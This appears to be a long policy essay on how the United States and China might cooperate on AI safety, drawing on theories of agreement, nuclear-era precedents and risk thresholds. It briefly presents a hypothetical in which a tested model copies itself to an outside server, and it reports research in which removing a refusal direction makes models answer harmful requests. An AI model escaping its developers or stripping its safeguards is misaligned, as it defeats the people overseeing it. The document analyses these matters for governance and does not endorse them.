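The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how people settle legal disputes without agreeing on fundamental principles. They agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and leave out deeper explanations. Two judges may both hold that a company must pay for a polluted well, one to deter polluters and the other because the owner had a right to clean water. Sunstein observes that when people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Diplomats who can't agree on what to do often move to something more abstract instead, such as a statement in favor of responsible AI.

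In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with conflicting religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. A Catholic may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because no church has authority over anyone. Sunstein's judges, by contrast, agree on a decision but perhaps not on any principle.

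Rawls contrasted overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. His example was a treaty between two states with opposing aims. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power, because each side would still believe in its principles even after becoming strong enough to ignore them. Few agreements between the United States and China would meet that standard.

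Neither idea requires anyone to call a measure value-neutral. An official who presents a test as pure engineering implies that the only question is whether it works, while one who offers it as an incompletely theorized agreement accepts that the two governments may want it for different reasons. But people who make such agreements often leave their reasons unstated. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled a UNESCO meeting in the 1940s at which champions of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. Such silence can cause the same misunderstandings as a claim of neutrality, so rivals who want to avoid them have to put their differences on record.

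Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted to reconcile scholars who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, with scholars who worry about far more powerful future systems. For example, both camps might support limits on publishing research that criminals could misuse, one because it worries about fraud and misinformation and the other because it worries about where open development would eventually lead. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent, but they admit that others may dispute whether a problem is urgent.

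Stix and Maas also list several dangers. The parties may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break down suddenly when a new question comes up. By acting early, they may cut short a conversation that would have led both to prefer a different policy. If they agree only on something like "responsible AI development," they have stopped discussing their principles and still have no policy. Stix and Maas were writing about researchers who all wanted AI policy to be responsible and ethical. Rival governments also want to get ahead of each other, which gives them a reason to exploit any gap in the text.

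ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, apply both ideas to relations between East Asia and the West. They think misunderstanding undermines trust more than people suppose, and fundamental disagreement less. For instance, many Westerners thought China's social credit system was a single platform rating 1.4 billion people, when it was a network of separate schemes. Correcting such errors would reduce the disagreement, and where real disagreement remained, the two sides could still adopt the same rule for different reasons.

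ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that states can do this. But no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it shows agreement only among countries that had no such weapons to give up.

Their other example is human rights, which people have defended from both Western and Buddhist premises. They use it to answer the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who argued that norms with several justifications risk becoming too "thin" to have any moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is more robust when several outlooks support it. The later history of human rights only partly bears this out. In 1966 the United Nations turned its declaration of rights into two treaties, and each rival has ratified only the one that suited its own outlook. The United States has ratified the treaty on civil and political rights but not the one on economic and social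 rights, while China has done the opposite.

Gabbott later noted in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that the proposal drew surprisingly little attention outside universities. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a more recent study of how people in different settings understand ethical values for AI, complicates the proposal. It found that participants accepted the usual values but gave them different meanings in different contexts. It recommends institutions that keep interpreting and revising shared values, and warns that including more people does not remove differences in power. If that is right, rivals who cleared up their misunderstandings would still face the question of whose interpretation prevails.

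### A case the measure did not foresee

The 2026 dialogue between Washington and Beijing somewhat resembles an incompletely theorized agreement. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* records how each government explained it in May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models." A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson spoke of AI's contribution to human civilization and the common welfare. By November Bessent was saying that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

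Suppose a company finds that a model under test has copied itself to an outside server, and its engineers delete the copy within an hour. The copy harmed nobody, and no criminal obtained it. A government that joined the arrangement to keep models away from criminals would see no reason to send an alert, but one that joined because it feared losing control of AI would think the channel existed for this kind of event. If the second government learned of the escape from a newspaper a month later, it might conclude that the first had cheated.

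If the two governments had recorded their different reasons at the start, those officials would at least have an innocent explanation for the silence, but they still wouldn't know whether the agreement required an alert. Courts can work with incompletely theorized agreements because a judge will rule on the next case, usually by comparing it with earlier ones. Washington and Beijing have no judge, so they would need a substitute, such as a duty to discuss any incident that either side thinks the other should have reported.

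The two governments could also choose measures that officials can carry out without thinking about the reasons behind them, such as a fixed list of tests to run before each release. But the list would go out of date as models improved, and the governments would need their reasons again when they revised it.

### Interests and the nuclear locks

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda, sets out two ways to explain what states do about AI. Some scholars study how interests differ among states and what states could gain by cooperating. Others study how norms spread and how activists and international organizations promote them. If interests determine what states do, we should expect rivals to share safety technology when an accident on the other side could hurt them too, whatever they call the technology.

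The standard example is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed with NATO allies. American officials also explained the principle of the lock to the Soviet Union but kept the detailed designs secret. According to RAND, the United States wanted to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission could have destroyed an American city, so the United States benefited from better Soviet locks even if it didn't trust or approve of the Soviet government.

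The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared this case with later ones in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Soviet engineers could build a simple lock once they had the idea. More complex safety technology depends on know-how that specialists pass on in person, and Ding argues that they need an established relationship to share it without giving away weapons secrets. RAND draws a similar lesson for AI. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped them cooperate on the locks, while a lack of contact impeded sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favor sharing.

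If this reading is correct, a shared interest was not enough. But the Pakistani case is ambiguous. RAND also reports that American policymakers feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had more control over them, which could have increased the overall danger. That concern was about interests, and it might have stopped the transfer even if the experts had known one another for years.

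The locks were not value-neutral either. A permissive action link lets the central leadership, rather than the local commander, decide whether a weapon can be used. Leaders in Washington and Moscow both wanted that arrangement, so they had no need to discuss it. The example supports the view that rivals can share a technology with a political choice built into it, as long as they would make the same choice. It offers little evidence about a stop test for AI, where they might choose differently.

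The transfer was also easier than most AI cooperation would be. The United States could describe a lock without helping anyone build a better bomb, but some AI safety methods are not so harmless to share. The Soviet Union promised nothing in return, so neither side had an agreement to break.

### The hawkish version

Some people who look to interests conclude that China wants safety talks for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the May 2026 summit, McGuire argues that China sees the talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. McGuire reasons that China won't accept limits that would slow it down as long as it thinks it can close the gap. It might still find talks useful, since it gives up little by talking and could delay tighter controls.

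McGuire attributes some of this to history. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions weakened the Soviet Union. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into their first agreements on a hotline and on nuclear testing within nine months. McGuire accepts that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons was sensible but denies that it is a template, because he thinks there is no other military field in which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

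McGuire proposes pairing the talks with export controls tight enough to widen the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. If China were far behind and afraid of American systems, it would have reason to accept limits on both countries. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect superior American models to detect cheating.

The early nuclear age is an awkward precedent for this plan. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb three years later. The main treaties limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A state that is far behind may want limits on the leader, as McGuire expects, but it may also suspect that any agreement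 would keep it behind permanently.

Suspicion of Chinese motives crosses party lines in Washington. Semafor quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property, while the Republican James Lankford supported one. Thorbecke reported that Chinese commentators suspect the talks are a tool for holding China back. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials have defended the talks by arguing that they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument is a good answer to a skeptical senator, but it may also feed Chinese suspicion because officials in Beijing can read it.

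If interests determine whether rivals cooperate, an obvious approach is a trade, since China wants advanced chips and the United States wants safer Chinese models. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by Domino Theory, thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, rejects any such "chips for safety" deal and adds that a grand bargain to ease the whole AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. The trade would be lopsided because China would keep the chips permanently but could drop its safety commitment at any time, perhaps without anyone noticing.

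Singer prefers a narrow conversation about extreme risks, with limits on what each side reveals. The two countries could compare how they organize red teams but would not share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model. Singer thinks such a conversation has become possible because China now takes extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for them, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results resembled Anthropic's. Singer, McGuire and Mallaby all reason from national interest but recommend three different policies.

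### Which interests governments notice

They disagree partly because a government has many interests, and the way people describe a problem affects which interests officials consider. Bessent's talk of nonstate actors directs attention to criminals and terrorists, whom both governments fear. Describing the same models as weapons in the hands of the Chinese army would make cooperation sound foolish. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, makes the choice of description explicit. Helping a missile's owner makes no sense, since the danger comes from who controls it, but an outbreak threatens everybody, so each country gains if the other has good laboratories and reports early.

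McGuire's own account of the Cuban Missile Crisis gives this some support. The United States and the Soviet Union had an interest in avoiding nuclear war well before October 1962. The crisis made their leaders feel that interest more vividly, and agreements followed. But a better analogy might not have had the same effect as a near-disaster. Covid-19 is a discouraging case for Yang, since it was an actual pathogen and the American and Chinese governments still spent much of the pandemic blaming each other for it.

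Hostile descriptions may have more effect than friendly ones. Domino Theory quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, responding to an Anthropic memo that called for tighter export controls. He warned that a strategy which publicly ties Chinese progress to illicit extraction and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier." It is hard to know how much of that damage would come from the language and how much from the controls.

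### Where the four views make different predictions

The four views can all explain a successful agreement after the fact. They differ more usefully in what they lead one to expect beforehand.

| | The technical framing helps | The framing hides value choices | Rivals should leave reasons open | Interests decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can rivals separate the technical part? | Yes, if the tasks are narrow | Only until someone has to apply the results | Yes, if people can carry out the measure without a shared reason | Yes, if sharing does not strengthen the rival |
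| Do channels survive crises? | Often, because experts stay in touch | Not if the crisis turns on a term that each side reads differently | Yes, if the parties have a procedure for disputes | Only while both sides still gain |
| Do vague terms break agreements? | Seldom, because experts can settle the details later | Yes, at the first hard case | Yes, if the measure itself is vague | Only if one side already wants to leave |
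| Does framing add anything to interest? | Yes, it gives officials cover and common measurements | Yes, but it does damage later | Yes, an open record of differences prevents false accusations | Very little |

Cases in which joint technical work stops are the most useful for judging whether that work can be separated from values. If engineers get stuck on a question that no measurement can answer, such as whose orders a model should obey, the critics of the technical framing are right. If the work goes smoothly until a security agency decides that the rival is learning too much, the rivals' interests explain the breakdown better.

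MacCarthy (2026) expected a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 to bring tighter controls on chips but not to end the dialogue. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the announcement of an event ten days later, still described the two countries as moving forward with the talks and an emergency channel. This doesn't show whether expert contact or shared interests kept the dialogue going, since advocates of either explanation could have predicted it. If the channel lasted after one government had stopped gaining from it, that would be much better evidence for expert ties.

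Advocates of leaving reasons open expect vagueness to cause trouble when it leaves unclear what a treaty prohibits, but not when it only leaves unclear why.

Nobody can run the same negotiation twice with different wording to find out whether framing adds anything. Comparing the 2024 meeting in Geneva with the 2026 dialogue, which had a narrower official purpose, doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because the two sides' interests also changed. China had started to invest more in AI safety, and the Mythos announcement had given both leaders a new reason to act. If the 2026 talks achieve more, those changes could account for it.

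## Which parts of AI safety work depend on values

Two governments can check how many chips a data center holds without agreeing on what AI is for, but deciding how a chatbot should answer political questions requires them to discuss politics. Most safety work falls between these two examples. A rough order, from least to most dependent on values, is verification tools, security practice, incident reports, interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, release thresholds and alignment targets.

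### Verification, security and incidents

Verification tools for AI mostly deal with hardware. They might show where a country's AI chips are, or how much computing power a company used to train a model. Rivals can share designs and work together to find ways to break them, because each wants a tool that the other can't fool. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that an agreement between the United States and China would need mechanisms that work without full trust. Its examples include tracking the location of chips and remote attestation, in which a computer gives a distant inspector cryptographic proof of what it is running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. The method produces raw evidence of how much computing a cluster of chips did, but someone must still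 judge whether that broke the agreement.

The value choices therefore lie mostly in the agreement, which sets the limit. But a verification tool can also affect people who aren't party to the agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that someone could use verification mechanisms for harmful ends. For instance, a government might use records of who is training which model to watch its own scientists, who could consider the tool unfair even if Washington and Beijing both called it fair.

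Security practice includes protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common standards for this, and ways for outsiders to confirm that a laboratory meets them without seeing the weights. Countries already write cryptographic standards together while keeping their own implementations secret. Disputes arise over whom to protect the weights from. A company may want to keep out everyone, including its own government, while that government may want access. A standard for protecting weights also rests on the view that developers should keep them secret, but many Chinese developers publish theirs.

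Rivals could agree on an incident report form that records what a system did, when, and how its operators stopped it. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that nobody made public. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a shared standard would also have to define an "AI incident" and set how serious one must be to require a report. The Chinese and American governments would both count a model shutting down a power grid. A Chinese regulator might also count a model spreading banned political claims to millions of people, while an American official might see nothing to report.

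### Looking inside a model

Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen openly available chat models, some American and some Chinese, and found that refusal depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity. Erasing that direction made the models answer harmful requests they would normally decline, and adding it made them decline harmless ones.

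The finding doesn't depend on why a developer wanted the refusal. An engineer could use the same knowledge to strengthen a model's refusal to explain nerve gas or to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Rivals can share the method and still disagree about what to look for. Neither rival is likely to give the other access to its best models, so joint work would probably use models whose weights are already public.

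### Tests for dangerous abilities

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls better tests for dangerous abilities an area of shared global interest. A small poll supports this. Before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and the danger from nonstate actors were among the topics with the best combined scores for feasibility and value. Kimmel thinks this is because the two sides can discuss these threats technically and their interests generally align. The respondents came from Kimmel's own contacts and referrals, and the former officials were all American, so the poll is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks feasible.

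The Singapore agenda lists psychological manipulation as a dangerous ability alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, but agreement on manipulation is harder to reach. Two governments that fear the same virus may define manipulation differently, since each tends to see the other's public messaging as propaganda.

Testers must also decide which version of a model to examine. The Singapore agenda warns that most current tests underestimate the worst case. To correct for this, some researchers test a version without the safeguards that make it refuse, or slightly alter the model's internal workings. Tests of the public version measure what an ordinary user can get from the model, while tests without the safeguards measure what a thief might get. Both are legitimate, and the choice between them depends partly on how likely theft is and partly on how much the tester worries about it.

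The result of an evaluation also depends on how much access the evaluators have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the European Union's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. They describe three levels of access, from sending questions to a model and reading its answers, with almost no other information, to full access to its internals. Two governments could both promise appropriate testing but give testers very different chances of finding a problem.

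### Release thresholds

Somebody has to turn test results into a decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's policy, under which senior leaders review a report on the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". A simple calculation shows that such a decision requires more than the evidence.

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let *B* be the cost of blocking a safe model, such as lost medical research or lost business, and *L* the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the model then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*, because it is a mistake only if the model is safe. Releasing it has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as

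*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose a cautious state thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, its threshold is 1 percent. A bolder state thinks it would be 9 times as bad, so its threshold is 10 percent. Both correctly read the same report, which puts *p* at 4 percent. For the cautious state, the expected loss is 3.96 from releasing the model and 0.96 from blocking it, so it blocks the model. For the bolder state, the expected loss is 0.36 from releasing and 0.96 from blocking, so it releases the model.

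Further tests could end the disagreement by pushing *p* below 1 percent or above 10 percent, but a single result may not move it far. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much one result can change the odds that a model is dangerous. In one example, the unacceptable rate of harmful behavior is twice the acceptable rate. When harm is rare, observing one case roughly doubles the odds, and a clean result hardly changes them. At 4 percent, the odds are 1 to 24. Doubling them raises *p* to about 7.7 percent, so the cautious state would still block the model and the bolder one would still release it.

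*B* and *L* depend on facts and interests as well as values. How many people a dangerous model would hurt is a factual question, although a hard one. Interests matter because a country that releases a model keeps much of the profit while people elsewhere bear part of the danger. If each government counts only harm to its own citizens, two governments with identical morals can still set different thresholds.

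*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* describes a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition system, Rekognition, that shows the problem on a smaller scale. The American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40 percent were people of color, a disproportionate share. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the score above which the system reports a match, lower than Amazon recommended for such a sensitive use. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also misses more real ones. Choosing a threshold therefore requires a judgment about how many innocent people the police may stop in order to catch one more suspect, which the system can't make. Part of the dispute was factual, because the ACLU had not described in detail how it assembled the photographs.

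AI companies rarely publish anything like *B* and *L*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they mostly use capability thresholds instead, like those in the company frameworks that Silva examined. Rivals could adopt the same capability threshold without agreeing on how bad a disaster would be, so such thresholds are promising candidates for Sunstein's kind of agreement. But many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes a rival's latest release, each country can say its own model adds almost no risk because the other has already released something similar.

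*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 agenda, lists carefully defined risk thresholds as a possible area of mutual interest. That is plausible for the methods used to set thresholds, but the methods don't determine how high a threshold should be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to err on the side of safety when data are scarce. This amounts to setting *L* high relative to *B*, although it sounds like ordinary scientific caution. A government that fears falling behind might set *L* low relative to *B* instead.

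In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that setting a risk threshold means deciding how much danger a society will accept, and that AI companies and safety organizations have taken that decision away from the public. They also accuse those groups of using a supposed arms race to justify looser standards for military AI. If they are right, calling thresholds technical would lead rivals to negotiate over numbers that neither public had accepted.

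### Can scientists simply report the probability?

In the threshold example, the scientist supplies *p* and the government supplies *B* and *L*. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the two roles can be separated.

According to the argument from inductive risk, judging whether an AI model is safe depends on values. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject one. That decision depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Someone checking a drug for a deadly ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. If Rudner is right, a scientist who declares a model "safe" has already judged how serious an error would be.

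Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Suppose a test suggests that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The same evidence for this hypothesis might be strong enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but too weak to justify vaccinating children. Scientists who don't know how people will use the vaccine can't judge how harmful a mistake would be, but they don't need to if they report only the probability. For AI, this would let an international panel publish a probability and leave each government to apply its own threshold.

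Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 4 percent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 4 percent, which again requires a value judgment. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a scientist can report a range and say how uncertain it is. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, because they must make value judgments when deciding how to communicate their results.

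The more damaging answer to Jeffrey is in Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which argues that values can affect the probability before anyone reports it, because scientists risk error when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Its main example is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in laboratory animals. A strict standard of statistical significance makes researchers less likely to blame dioxin wrongly but more likely to miss a real effect, and a looser standard does the reverse. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors. Experts also disagreed over whether particular rat tissue samples were cancerous, so even the raw data involved a judgment (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Objectivity*).

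AI testers face similar choices. Suppose a model gives a partly correct answer to a question about growing a pathogen. A grader who fears missing a danger will mark it as dangerous help, while one who fears a false alarm will not. After a thousand such answers, the two graders could report quite different values of *p*. A government that received both numbers might mistake the difference for a factual disagreement.

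In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen argues that Douglas fails to refute Jeffrey's objection or a related one by the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and noted that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards of inference. A researcher who applies the usual 5 percent significance standard makes no new moral judgment each time, although the profession may have made one when it adopted that standard.

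Levi's point suggests that American and Chinese testers could agree beforehand on how to grade borderline answers, so that both reports rest on the same value judgments about grading. The reports could still be wrong, but they would be comparable, and any remaining disagreement would lie mostly in *B* and *L*, where each government could see it. Although *p* would still depend on values, the two sides could settle the smaller value choices once, at a technical meeting, and leave the large one to politicians.

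There may also be no defensible probability to report. Jeffrey acknowledged that many statisticians thought some hypotheses had no justifiable probability, and the hypothesis that a new kind of AI system will cause a catastrophe may well be one of them. One alternative he discussed is the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the threshold example, a government following this rule would block every model that might be dangerous if it thought releasing a dangerous model was worse than blocking a safe one. Jeffrey called this rule a counsel of extreme conservatism. Two governments that agreed on all the evidence, and even on *B* and *L*, could still disagree about whether to follow it.

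### Alignment targets and official definitions

Values matter most in choosing an alignment target. Gabriel separated that choice from the work of building values into a system. Governments have already begun choosing alignment targets.

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or that damages the country's image, and they also require developers to prevent discrimination. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee turned the rules into a test that lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with violations of core socialist values. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it is supposed to answer. An American engineer could easily run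 this test and would recognize the trade-off between refusing too much and too little, but would object to the choice of questions.

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. The order restricts much less speech than the Chinese rules do, because it covers only what the government buys and not what companies may offer the public. But it still includes a judgment about what neutrality means that many Americans reject.

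The two targets have already conflicted. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for tests of whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. That September, the Commerce Department's AI center reported that, in its tests, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as American models did. Chinese law may require some of the conduct that the American test counted as a fault.

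*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a way to measure neutrality without assuming that one side is right. Researchers would ask people on each side of a controversy whether an answer fairly includes their view. The best answer would have equal approval from every side, at the highest level possible. This works better than telling a model to be objective, since a model can mislead people with true statements by omitting other relevant facts. But somebody must still decide which groups count as sides, and Stray's method includes every significant group. A government that bans arguments for Taiwanese independence could not accept an answer that presented them fairly. Equal approval is also a democratic value, as Stray's defense of it shows.

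Even the names of shared goals differ. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an official text on AI *anquan* can treat malfunctioning robots, stolen data and political stability as one subject. English has separate words, but governments switch between them too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

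"Controllable" is another of the words Critch described, which people agree on because they understand them differently. In Western safety research it usually means that operators can correct a system or shut it down. Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI at a conference in July 2026. Kimmel warns that in Chinese usage such words may refer to protecting domestic technology and national security from foreign threats, as they have in cybersecurity. In 2014, Chinese regulators told banks to adopt "secure and controllable" technology. Foreign suppliers feared they would have to hand over source code or lose the business, and Beijing suspended the rules the next year. A model that runs on Chinese chips and meets Chinese regulators' requirements could be controllable in that sense even if nobody could reliably stop it.

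Alignment researchers rarely give clearer definitions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values. It also found that 82 percent used people's preferences in place of their values, and 91 percent did not name a group whose values the system should follow.

The way the reviewers chose the papers explains part of this. They began with four much-cited papers on training models with human feedback and collected 576 others that cited them between 2016 and 2024. They then sorted these by number of citations and kept 94 in which values were a central concern. This method was bound to select many papers about preferences, and the results describe an influential line of research up to 2024. The reviewers also scored the papers themselves and agreed only about 75 percent of the time on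 whether a paper defined values, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

The review treats the missing definitions as a failure, but they may also make the methods easier to share. One paper in the sample presents its approach as compatible with any ethical outlook or legal system, given enough feedback, and another describes a model trained on Chinese laws and texts on morality. Rivals could use the same training method and supply different feedback. Keeping the feedback separate becomes harder as developers replace human raters with AI models, a trend the review also documents. A Chinese laboratory that used an American model to grade its training data would adopt some of that model's judgments, perhaps without noticing.

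### Security risk gives a different order

Governments also have to ask what a rival might learn or damage during joint work. Bucknall and colleagues compared research areas on that basis. They identified four risks of cooperation:

- It could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology.
- It could give a hostile partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

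Bucknall and colleagues then applied these risks to verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They rated verification favorably because it usually confirms a claim that someone has already made. For example, proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't teach anyone to train a better model. The parties can also limit what inspectors see, as the Open Skies Treaty did by allowing observation flights only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A partner might still build a weakness into the verification tools so that it could fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

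Protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices, also did well. They mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems to write them. Infrastructure is riskier because computers bought for safety research can also train harmful models. Evaluations can reveal how to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" is useful in testing, but it also made them better at many tasks.

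Bucknall and colleagues assess security risk, not conflict over values, and an area of work can involve one without the other. The table lists their judgments beside the value disputes described above.

| Joint work | Security risk, according to Bucknall and colleagues | Likely dispute over values |
|---|---|---|
| Checking how much computing power a training run used | Low, if inspectors see little else | Small |
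| Common thresholds for unacceptable risk | Low | Large |
| Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | High | Fairly small, where both sides fear criminals |
| Tests for false or biased content | Low | Very large |

Bucknall and colleagues recommend that rivals cooperate on tests for false or biased content because they can do so without revealing secrets. But rivals designing such a test together would have to decide whether an answer about Taiwan was false, and the rules in Beijing and Washington point to opposite answers. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that protocols can become more politicized than other research, and that states and companies use standard-setting to advance their own interests. Checking computing power is the only item in the table that does well on both protecting secrets and avoiding disputes over values, and the methods for it are still at an early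 stage.

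## Test-ban seismology: experts who divided by nation

In 1958, detecting nuclear explosions seemed like a job that scientists from rival states could do together, much as checking computing power does now. An explosion had either happened or not, so the governments discussing a test ban sent experts to design a monitoring system before the diplomats met. The experts agreed on one in less than eight weeks, but the next year many of them accused each other of distorting data.

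### The 1958 Conference of Experts

After 1946 the United States insisted on a working control system before any nuclear arms agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. In 1957 American negotiators suggested that scientists from both sides work out how to monitor a test ban. According to the historian Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called the proposal a delaying tactic and said that technical experts could not solve political problems. President Dwight Eisenhower refused to hold political talks until the scientists had agreed. He called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect" in a letter of April 28, 1958, and Khrushchev gave way in May.

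The two governments read that sentence differently. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the Soviets thought the technical meeting was a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans thought it would show whether a treaty was feasible. Washington also hadn't decided what it would do if the scientists reached an agreement. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that the State Department drafted Eisenhower's letter without consulting the Department of Defense or the Atomic Energy Commission, both of which opposed a ban.

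Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters in June that the American experts would treat detection as a "purely scientific technical matter" and would probably need no political guidance. But he also said they might conclude, for example, that an imperfect system was "good enough" because it had a 75 percent chance of catching a violation. Whether 75 percent is good enough depends on how bad it would be to miss a secret test. Dulles was leaving that judgment to physicists, and it is the same kind of choice as setting a release threshold for an AI model.

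The choice of delegates suggests that officials knew the physicists' opinions would matter. The three American members were an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter, and the chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, whom colleagues considered neutral. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat.

Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries held 30 sessions in Geneva in July and August. They spent the first two days arguing about the agenda, because the Soviets wanted a promise that testing would end if the conference succeeded. The Western side insisted on a technical agenda and got it. But Scoville, an adviser to the American delegation, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the conference had political overtones throughout.

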